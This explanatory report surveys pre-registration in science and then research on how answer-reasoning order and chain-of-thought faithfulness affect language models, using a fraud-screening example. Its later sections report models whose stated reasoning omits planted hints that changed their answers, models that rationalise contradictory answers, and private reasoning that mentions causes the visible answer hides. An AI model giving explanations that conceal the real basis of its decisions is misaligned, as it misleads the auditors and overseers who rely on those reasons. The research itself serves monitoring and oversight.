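Suppose two researchers support the same hypothesis with the same data. One wrote the hypothesis down beforehand and so *predicted* the data, while the other designed the hypothesis to fit the data, which philosophers call *accommodation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that William Whewell thought in the nineteenth century that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, and that John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant.

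Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, seems to favour Mill. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The formula does not include the date on which a hypothesis was proposed. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger, and that a mere guess gains no support from being made early.

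The philosopher Colin Howson made a similar point about theories that leave a number open. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 20%. One implies the observed result, while the other implies it only if its open number has one particular value out of ten equally likely ones. The version with that value therefore started at 2%. After the result is observed, the theory that needed no adjustment is ten times as probable as the adjusted one. This difference comes from the starting probabilities, so calculating it doesn't require knowing when each theory was written down.

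Yet in the earlier calculation, a significant result meant a 64% chance of a real effect or a 15% chance, depending on how the researcher had obtained it. Bayes' rule can account for this too. A reader multiplies the prior odds, which were 1 to 9, by how much more likely the report would be if the effect were real than if it were not. This factor is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, for a single planned test, and about 1.00 / 0.64, or 1.6, for the best of 20 tests. The reader has to know which procedure the researcher followed to choose the right factor, and a dated plan is evidence about that.

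Most philosophers who still defend prediction hold that a successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue and has no special force of its own. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) explains that the stronger view, on which prediction does have special force, has lost ground because it gives a rather mysterious importance to how a hypothesis came about.

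A thought experiment by Patrick Maher illustrates the weaker view. One person correctly calls 99 coin tosses in advance and then predicts heads for the hundredth. Another watches the 99 tosses and then also predicts heads. Both make the same prediction from the same evidence, but most people would bet on it only if it came from the first person. The odds against guessing 99 tosses are more than a billion billion billion to one, so she almost certainly has some method that works. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternated between heads and tails. Both people then seem about equally credible about the next toss, since anyone could see the pattern.

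Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that successful prediction helps to rule out *overfitting*. Real data contain random error, and a theory overfits when it matches the data so closely that it fits the error too, which makes its later predictions worse. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from the whole set. Penny's success on data she had not used is a sign that she did not overfit the part she had, whereas Annie could have overfitted the whole set.

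They also say when this stops mattering. Statisticians can estimate how well a model will predict new data from its fit and its complexity:

Score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose the data have a log probability of −40 under a ten-parameter curve and −45 under a two-parameter line. The curve fits better, but subtracting one for each parameter gives it a score of −50 against the line's −47, so the line should predict better. A reader who can compute both scores learns nothing more from knowing which model came first. If the reader doesn't know the theories, or how Penny and Annie arrived at them, Penny's successful prediction is a reason to prefer her theory. Hitchcock and Sober don't say how often scientists are in each situation.

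Readers of an ordinary paper often see only the final analysis and not the attempts that preceded it, so they can learn something from knowing whether the hypothesis came before the data that they can't learn from the paper itself. Accommodation, or fitting a claim to data already in hand, is harmless where the method leaves no room for choice. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a class's average test score, which a teacher calculates from the scores themselves. She contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some would appear related by chance.

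Accommodation may even have an advantage. Dellsén points out that a scientist who has already announced a hypothesis has a motive to fake data that support it, while one who designed the hypothesis around existing data had no such motive when collecting them. Pre-registration therefore protects against selective analysis but not against invented data.

### What happened when researchers registered their plans

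*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 did. None of the earlier trials had registered a main outcome in advance, but all of the later ones had.

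In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, they might have reported success in nearly half of the trials, not far below the 57% of the earlier period. This is the best evidence that registration made the difference, because it comes from the registered trials alone and doesn't depend on comparing the two periods.

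The comparison between eras is weaker because every trial after the cut-off was registered and none before it was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The funding institute had also become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations (the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, for example), but they say they cannot show that registration caused the decline.

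These figures are poor evidence that registries reduced *publication bias*, the tendency to publish positive results and leave others unpublished, although Maziarz cites them for that purpose. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so the choice of outcome more likely explains the figures.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in each was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

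A 96% success rate is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis were true and every test had 80% power, only 80% of the tests would succeed. Some failures must have gone unpublished, or some researchers must have turned them into successes. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because researchers choose when to submit a Registered Report. They may prefer the format for risky ideas or for replicating findings they already doubt, and both would lower the success rate. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible factor but don't claim that it explains the whole gap.

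The evidence for ordinary pre-registration is much weaker. Pick and colleagues found only one study that had examined it separately from Registered Reports. It compared pre-registered psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge with similar unregistered ones. The share of positive results was 69% in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, which should have helped them detect real effects and could have hidden a drop in false positives, but the researchers still found no difference after adjusting for sample size.

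One explanation is that many plans are too loose to constrain anyone, and that researchers don't always follow the strict ones. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 registered psychology studies and found only one that disclosed all its departures from the plan. Van den Akker and colleagues (2023) found that about half of the registered psychology studies they examined left out at least one registered hypothesis, which readers could not have discovered from the paper alone.

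Researchers can also write vague plans unintentionally. Van Drimmelen and colleagues (2024) watched medical researchers carry out a registered trial in the Netherlands. The researchers made some decisions without noticing that there were alternatives, so they could not have put those decisions in the plan. Detailed plans do seem to help, however. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test results from economics and found less p-hacking only where researchers had registered a detailed analysis plan.

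### A retraction

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to strongly support these reforms. It described 16 new findings from four laboratories that used large samples, pre-registration and open methods. When the laboratories repeated one another's experiments, 86% of the attempts succeeded. The team included Brian Nosek, one of the best-known advocates of pre-registration, and Leif Nelson, who had helped to show that flexible analysis can produce statistically significant evidence for the false claim that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger.

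*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Jessica (2024) recounts in a statistics blog post, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, that a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had led to an investigation of more than seven months. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the paper incorrectly stated that its authors had pre-registered the analysis behind its title, and they had also chosen outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data".

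The retraction removes a much-noticed piece of evidence that the reforms work, though it does not establish that the 16 findings were false. It also shows the risk of relying on registrations without reading them. For months, reviewers and readers accepted the paper's statement that a registration existed, but they could only learn whether the plan covered the main claim by opening the registrations.

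### What a plan cannot fix

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) object that pre-registration addresses the wrong problem. In Maziarz's summary, they think that a result is credible because a good theory explains it, and that using statistical tests correctly adds little. On their view, psychologists should therefore work on sharper theories.

The earlier arithmetic suggests they are half right. Suppose better theories raised the share of true hypotheses from 10% to 50%. A significant result picked from 20 tests would then have a 61% chance of being real, about the same as a registered result under the weaker theories. But a registered result would have a 94% chance. Better theories do not make p-hacking harmless, and registering a weak hypothesis does not make it more likely to be true. Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who defends pre-registration, claims more modestly that it lets other people judge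 whether the test could have gone against the hypothesis.

Mark Rubin replies that this works only if researchers are not allowed to depart from the plan. Lakens thinks they sometimes should, because the plan may contain a mistake or the data may violate an assumption of the chosen test, and following the plan would then produce a worse answer. A researcher who reports both the planned and improved analyses gives the reader most of what each side wants.

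Maziarz raises a different objection, which applies even when the plan is perfect and everyone follows it. Results often depend on small choices in design and analysis, and experienced researchers may know which ones will favour the result they want. A drug company could register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit, or one that compares its drug with a plain sugar pill when a placebo that mimicked the drug's side effects would be a harder test. Maziarz calls this *pre-hacking*. Journals also reward novelty, so each new team has a reason to register a design that might contradict the last team's result. If 20 teams each test a treatment that does nothing, using the usual 5% significance threshold, one of them should get a false positive on average, even if all 20 are honest.

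This is an argument from incentives, and nobody has counted how often researchers pre-hack. Registration also makes the problem easier to see. A public registry can show that 20 teams ran the trial and one succeeded, and if researchers chose the sugar pill, their registered plan shows that too. Maziarz doubts that counting the attempts is enough when every team has used a different design. He accepts that registration makes individual results more credible, and he mostly objects to the hope that it will make the literature consistent.

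A study can follow its registered plan exactly and still be a bad test. Suppose the company that screens invoices registers a plan to measure how often its AI system's verdicts match the auditors' on 500 old invoices, and to count anything above 90% as a success. It follows the plan and gets 95%. The registration is good evidence that nobody picked the measure or the threshold after seeing the result. But if the auditors had read the system's verdicts before giving their own, some of that agreement is anchoring, and the study is poor evidence that the system can detect fraud.

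## How the order of reasons and answer changes the answer

A dated research plan helps readers judge a result without changing the data behind it, but asking a language model for its reasons first can change its answer. The company could therefore get different verdicts on the same invoice depending on whether it asks for the reasons or the verdict first.

### Early comparisons

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved examples in the prompt, each with its working written out, and large models then wrote out their own working too. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

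The examples might have helped only by prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge. To find out, the researchers moved the working in each example to after the answer. These are the results for another Google model, LaMDA 137B:

| Task | Answer only | Answer, then reasoning | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 6.5% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5% | 63.0% | 85.8% |
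| Joining the last letters of words | 5.8% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 49.0% | 50.2% | 99.6% |

Nearly all the gain disappeared when the model gave its reasoning after its answer. In another version, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens but no reasoning steps. The model scored 6.4% on GSM8K this way, so the content of the steps mattered, not just their length.

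Results from later models were less consistent. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, noticed that several models answered that 9.11 was greater than 9.9 and then gave reasons to support that answer. Xie tested four models on multiple-choice questions, asking for the answer first in one run and the reasons first in the other. Xie reasoned that if the two answers to a question differed, at least one had to be wrong.

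Neither order was better overall. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, putting the reasoning first raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 76.4% to 82.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 71.4% to 76.9%. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, three of the four models scored higher when the answer came first. Xie also showed each model both of its replies and asked for a final answer. These final answers usually scored slightly higher than either order alone, but when both replies contained the same wrong answer, the model almost always kept it.

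### Asking for an answer alone

Models often write out their working even when the prompt tells them not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 downloadable models for "only the final answer, without any working". On two maths benchmarks, the replies ran past 16 tokens 43% of the time, and about two-thirds of those replies contained a step towards the answer.

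The researchers therefore also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopping the model within 16 tokens. Forcing made a large difference for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with private reasoning switched off. On competition maths, a chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over direct answers they had only requested, and by 16.0 points over those they had forced.

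Qwen4-Max had replied at length to 79% of the requests for an answer alone. If long replies are as accurate as a full chain of thought and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, the gain over requested answers should be:

16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points

That is close to the 2.7 points they measured, so unrequested reasoning explains most of the difference. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing stopped the models from reasoning before their "direct" answers. Such comparisons can make reasoning first look less useful than it is. This problem probably affected Wei and colleagues' results less, because their prompts included examples that gave only the answer. When Ariel and colleagues added five such examples, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 44% to 4%.

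Answer-first replies can also be more accurate than replies with no explanation. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to give the answer first and then justify it. This raised accuracy in 85% of 117 model-benchmark pairings, compared with asking for the answer alone. The justification came too late to affect the answer, so they attribute the gain to the instruction, which was in the context from the start. The early warning in Tetlock and Kim's experiment had a similar effect on people.

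Sin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 15.6%, but low starting scores inflate it. Llama 3.1 8B's score on one maths competition more than doubled, but only from 4.4% to 10.7%. On GSM8K, the ten downloadable models' scores changed by between −1.7 and +2.2 points. Some of the gain could also come from replies that included some working before the answer.

### Swapping the order in models that read images

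In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Siting Liang and colleagues tested their two prompt templates on two small models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. One task was to decide whether a photograph supported a sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

They scored this task with F1, which is high only if most of the model's "contradiction" verdicts are right and it also finds most of the real contradictions. These are the scores for the contradiction cases:

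| | Reasoning-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 79.2 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 62.4 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL after training on explanations | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 after training on explanations | 83.5 | 86.4 |

Before the extra training, Qwen scored 27 points higher when it gave its reasons first, while LLaVA scored 13 points lower. The order made almost no difference to Qwen when the photograph supported the sentence (81.3 against 81.7). After the training, both models scored higher when they gave the answer first, by 1 to 5 points on all three kinds of case.

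A large difference between orders can mislead, as another task shows. Qwen had to match a caption to one of two images. When the first image was correct, it scored 71.5% reasoning-first and 42.5% answer-first. When the second was correct, it scored 55.5% and 82.5%. Its averages over both sets were 63.5% and 62.5%, so changing the order mostly changed which position it favoured.

Some reasoning-first errors were also failures to answer in the required format. Qwen sometimes explained itself and then wrote "none of the options", or invented a caption instead of choosing one. Software that reads the verdict automatically would still have to handle such replies, but they aren't evidence that reasoning made the model's judgement worse.

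### Agreement between orders as a test

Liang and colleagues also measured how often the two orders led to the same answer:

Consistency = questions with the same answer in both orders / all questions

Qwen's consistency on the contradiction cases rose from 58.1% before training to 93.5% afterwards. The researchers argue that if an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, it should hardly matter whether it comes before or after the answer, so large discrepancies between the two orders show that the explanations have no causal connection to the decision.

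This doesn't follow for reasoning-first explanations. When LaMDA joined the last letters of words, it was right 77.5% of the time when it reasoned first and never when it answered first, so the two orders could have agreed on at most 22.5% of the questions. Most likely, LaMDA needed to write out the steps. In Fu and colleagues' terms, a causal chain from reasons to answer should make the two orders disagree on hard questions, because answering first removes the steps that the answer depends on.

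High consistency is equally ambiguous. A model with a settled answer would give that answer in either order, even if its explanation had nothing to do with the answer. In the caption task, LLaVA nearly always chose the first image. When the second image was correct, its answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time, but its accuracy was 0.8%.

If the system calls the Marlow Pumps invoice legitimate when it answers first and fraudulent when it reasons first, the "legitimate" verdict probably didn't come from the kind of reasoning it writes before answering. The explanation it gives after that verdict could still accurately describe some quicker process that led to it.

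The score is more useful as a warning of errors, which is how Xie used it. Models whose two orders gave the same answer more often also tended to be more accurate, with correlations as high as 0.999. But each correlation is based on only four models, and part of the relationship is arithmetic, since two orders that are each right on 90% of the questions must agree on at least 80%. The company could reasonably send every invoice on which the orders disagree to a person, as long as it doesn't treat agreement as confirmation.

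A comparison of the two orders should also run each order twice, because a model that picks its tokens partly at random can give different answers even when the order stays the same. A better way to learn whether the reasons affect the answer is to keep the order and change the reasons, as Cox and colleagues did. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes another way, cutting the chain of reasoning short.

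### Training on explanations written from the answer

Developers often train a model on example explanations as well as correct answers, hoping it will learn why an answer is right. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on medical records from 42,566 people. The models had to predict who would be diagnosed with dementia within five years.

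Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who later received a diagnosis than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Across many training set-ups, models trained to give only the label averaged 0.734, while those trained to write a free-form explanation first averaged 0.604.

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the text of the explanations and changed only their position:

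| | Label only | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Putting the label first restored the lost performance, so the content of the explanations did not cause the drop. A clinical expert had also rated a sample of them highly for medical accuracy. When the researchers added five worked examples with explanations to the prompts of untrained models, the average score rose from 0.563 to 0.648.

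Su and colleagues think the cause is how they produced the explanations. They gave a model each patient's record and the correct label and asked it to explain the label, so it could select the facts that pointed to the known outcome. In the report's earlier notation, these explanations came from p(z | x, y), but a reasoning-first model has to write its own from p(z | x), without knowing y.

Suppose the company trained its invoice system this way. The explanation for a fraudulent invoice might begin with the changed bank account, while the one for an honest invoice might begin with the supplier's long record. The system would learn that a verdict of "fraudulent" follows an opening about the bank account. If a new invoice had both features, the system would have to choose an opening before working out the verdict, and a poor choice could lead to the wrong verdict. A system trained to give the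 verdict first would learn to predict it from the invoice and the records.

The explanations may also have emphasised risk factors that are common among people who never develop dementia. The experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributed. It used two small models and a test set of 853 people, but explanation-then-label training also did worse than label-only training on heart disease and stroke (0.632 against 0.669).

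In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same mismatch in general reasoning. They gave a large model questions with finished answers, had it write reasoning that led to each answer, and trained smaller models on the resulting examples. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%.

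Another possible cause is that the training questions contained little competition maths. But the way the reasoning was written did matter, because Qwen3-8B reached 44.2% when the large model wrote the reasoning from an abstract outline. On a benchmark of general chatbot requests, training on ordinary backward reasoning gave a score of 44.0, close to the 45.2 from training on reasoning written without the answer.

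Telling the writer to hide the answer did not help. Peng and colleagues measured how much the known answer steered each token:

Anchoring = average of [H(next token | question, reasoning so far) − H(next token | question, answer, reasoning so far)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A large difference means seeing the answer made the next token much easier to predict. On a rescaled version of this measure, a strict instruction to conceal the answer raised the score from 47.5 to 52.7, even though the text contained slightly fewer words from the answer. The outline method lowered the score to 33.3. The outline listed steps such as "calculate the ratio" without giving the values.

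Knowing the answer seems to do less harm when the explanation comes second. Sin and colleagues trained ten models only on justifications that followed an answer, and this improved their direct answers in 91% of model-benchmark pairs. Liang and colleagues had a model write the explanations for the photograph task from the correct labels, so the mismatch may also help explain why answering first became the better order after training.

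### Opinions and scores

Order can change answers even when there is no correct one. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to respond to a housing survey as Americans with a given political party and housing situation. The survey covered support for affordable housing two miles or an eighth of a mile from home. The researchers compared the answers each model gave when it explained itself before or after answering with those it gave without explaining itself.

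| Agreement with the unexplained choice | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

An explanation written after the choice cannot alter it, so the middle column is a rough baseline for changes caused by chance or by the instruction. Phi-4 changed 30% of its choices when it explained first and 21% when it explained second, so order accounts for only some of the changes. The effect of order was much clearer for Gemma.

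Explaining first lowered Gemma's average support by 0.36 points on a four-point scale, and Qwen's by 0.16. All three models mentioned distance more often when they explained first, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Writing about distance may have given it more weight in the choice, but the experiment did not test that. Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents could change the apparent public support just by moving the request for an explanation.

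The order can also matter when an AI model scores other models' work. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model rate short texts from 0 to 2 on qualities such as fluency. Earlier researchers had asked for an explanation and then a score, but Macocco and colleagues found that the model agreed more with human ratings when it gave the score first. Since they needed only the scores, this order also cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10.

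The evidence comes from one judge doing simple ratings, and the human raters were the researchers themselves. But it fits Kapetanovic and colleagues' finding that analysing each criterion first made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to an irrelevant earlier score. Judging whether a sentence is fluent takes few intermediate steps, so neither result shows that a judge should score first when it has to check a long calculation.

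### Field order in structured output

Companies often make a model reply in named fields so that other software can read the result. The invoice system might have one field for the verdict and another for the evidence. If the model fills them in the order listed, the developer chooses between reasoning-first and answer-first by ordering the fields.

The blog post *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* describes a test of reasoning-first and answer-first order on four OpenAI models from the GPT-4 era. In the easier task, the models classified the style of a painting, and field order changed accuracy by less than 2 points. The harder task also required them to convert the style's number into a string of a particular length. Putting the reasoning field first raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 3.9% to 10.2% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 7.8% to 6.5%. Choosing at random from the 30 strings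 would have scored about 3%, so the task was probably too hard to reveal much about order.

Field order should matter less for a model with private reasoning, because the model can work through the problem before filling in any field. The order may still matter when the model skips private reasoning. The wording of the request can also affect the answer. Sin and colleagues found that asking for a later justification helped some models even with private reasoning on.

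The riskiest arrangement is to switch private reasoning off to save money and also put the answer field first, because the model then can't reason before it answers. In competition maths, Qwen4-Max's forced answers were about 13 points less accurate than its requested ones, which often included working. An answer-first field could have a similar effect. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, so the risk mainly applies to other models.

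People need not read the system's output in the order it was written. The company could have the system write its evidence before its verdict, then show managers the verdict first and hide it from the auditor until she has formed her own view.

### Which order gives the better answer

Reasoning before answering is likely to help when the answer depends on intermediate results. Wei and colleagues found that it raised GPT-3's accuracy from 33.8% to 91.7% on multi-step arithmetic problems, but lowered it from 90.9% to 88.8% on single-step ones. But Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

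Answering before reasoning can be better for questions of common knowledge. Xie asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet when to watch out for vampires. When the model answered first, it correctly said that vampires aren't real, but when it reasoned first, it worked through vampire folklore and got the question wrong. Answering first may also suit quick ratings, predictions from many weak signals, and models that have learned from explanations written with the answer already known.

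Most of this evidence comes from old or small models. GPT-3 and LaMDA date from 2022 or earlier, Xie's models were current in 2024, and the photograph, dementia and housing experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The best evidence that a strong recent model still benefits from working before it answers comes from Qwen4-Max. Across the 29 smaller models, those with more accurate forced answers in competition maths also gained more from a chain of thought, so these results show no sign that better models stop benefiting from the steps.

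Checking the Marlow Pumps invoice means comparing account numbers, looking for a purchase order and confirming delivery, which favours giving the reasons before the answer. Ranking thousands of suppliers by their general risk of fraud is closer to the dementia task, and giving the score before the reasons may work better there. The company can test which works better for each task by trying both ways on old invoices whose outcomes it knows.

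## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

If the model settled on fraud when it read the supplier's name, the reasons in its reasoning-first reply justify a decision it had already made, even though they appear before the verdict. The company's auditor, who would like to treat those reasons as a commitment that the verdict had to follow from, would be wrong to do so in that case.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

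Researchers can test whether stated reasons omit a real cause by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues did this by biasing the prompt. In one version, according to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the correct option in a multiple-choice test was always (a). According to the summary in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the planted features changed models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

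*Lie to Me* (2026) tests newer reasoning models with hints. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong option at random and pointed to it in six ways. For example, they credited it to a Stanford professor, placed it in metadata labelled as the answer key, or presented it as coming from unauthorised access to the key. If a model chooses that option only when the hint is present, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

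Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. *Committed Before Reasoning* reports that in 25% to 39% of cases the models mentioned a hint they had used, while Cox and colleagues put the figure below 20%. The two figures probably describe different parts of the experiment, but under either one the models usually left the hint out.

A model's private reasoning can reveal more than its visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model's answer. The private reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.9% of them and the visible answer in only 32.9%, so an auditor who saw only the visible answers would have missed most of the mentions. The study searched for keywords, so a mention was not necessarily an admission that the hint mattered.

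*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to one option, and the model might then find real grounds for choosing it. Those grounds would be part of the cause of its answer, though not all of it. That is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it won't satisfy an auditor if the part left out is a prejudice against certain supplier names.

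### The same answer to opposite questions

Few real prompts contain planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for rationalization in prompts without them. It used 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so the correct answer was yes to one and no to the other. Fifteen models reasoned through each question ten times.

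One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents and incorrectly answered no. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

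A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and its errors went in the direction of that lean. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 2 pairs out of 4,834. All of these models are much older than today's leading ones.

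The contradictions don't prove that the answers were settled before the reasoning, because different wording might make a model recall different facts and then reach its answer by reasoning from them. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possible but think rationalization fits better, partly because models changed the facts in ways that supported their answers, such as giving a film two different release dates so that the same answer worked for both questions. They also found that part of the bias towards yes or no was already present inside the models before the reasoning began.

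The company's auditor could use the same method by asking the model, in separate sessions, whether the invoice is legitimate and whether it is fraudulent. If the model answers yes to both, at least one set of reasons is unreliable. Consistent answers would prove less, because a model biased against the supplier's name would also answer consistently.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The most direct way to find out when a model settles on its answer is to interrupt its reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic let a model write a full chain of thought and recorded its answer. They then cut the chain off after each sentence, asked for an answer immediately, and compared this *forced answer* with the original. The comparisons show when the forced answer starts to match the final one.

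Researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Without reasoning, the model could correctly answer 82% to 96% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so written steps were less useful for science.

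Reasoning can also change answers without improving them much. The model's answers depended on its reasoning more for logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam than for any other task except algebra, yet reasoning raised its accuracy on those questions by only one percentage point. Lanham and colleagues concluded that reasoning might be faithful even where it doesn't help.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to locate the sentence that settles the matter. Let pᵢ be the model's confidence in its forced answer after i sentences:

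Jump at sentence i = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They call the sentence with the largest jump the *commitment boundary*. Suppose the invoice system's confidence is 0.30 before it reasons, 0.35 after it compares the bank accounts, 0.91 after it finds no order, and 0.92 after it rechecks both. The jumps are 0.05, 0.56 and 0.01, so the boundary is the sentence about the missing order.

The change was usually abrupt. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Across four sets of maths, logic and science problems, the boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, but only 13% to 23% of the way through for Google's gemma-4-26B. Both models often rechecked their answer after the boundary, usually without changing it.

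These figures come from selected cases. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain for a question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, as well as chains that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. That made sense for locating useful reasoning, but it removed the cases in which the model had the right answer from the start, so the results can't show how common those cases are.

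In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found very little early commitment when he stopped two small Qwen 2.5 models after each reasoning step on 200 grade-school maths problems. The 3-billion-parameter model had the correct answer after one step on 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right, and the 7-billion-parameter model on 4.1%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 2% after one step to 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% with the full chain of reasoning.

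Each of those percentages represents about four problems, and the margins of error extend to roughly 9% and 10%. The measure also counts only correct answers, so Garcia's test would not detect a model that settled on a wrong answer immediately and then argued for it.

### Altering the reasoning

A forced answer shows what the model would say at a given moment, but not whether different reasoning would have changed the answer. Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. One problem required finding 24% of 30%. When the edited reasoning used 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. A model that had settled on 7.2% beforehand could have ignored the mistake.

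The private reasoning of newer models can also determine their answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into three models' reasoning to discourage them from naming a particular item in a list. For the typical question, an extreme version of the text cut the share of replies naming the item by 83 to 94 percentage points. A more plausible version cut it by 60 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Qwen3-235B.

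Garcia identified a flaw in many tests of this kind. Worked solutions in maths benchmarks often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When he corrupted the last third of such solutions, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model fell by 76 percentage points. When he removed the answer line first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model was mostly copying the last line, but a researcher who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the last steps contained the crucial calculation.

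He then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

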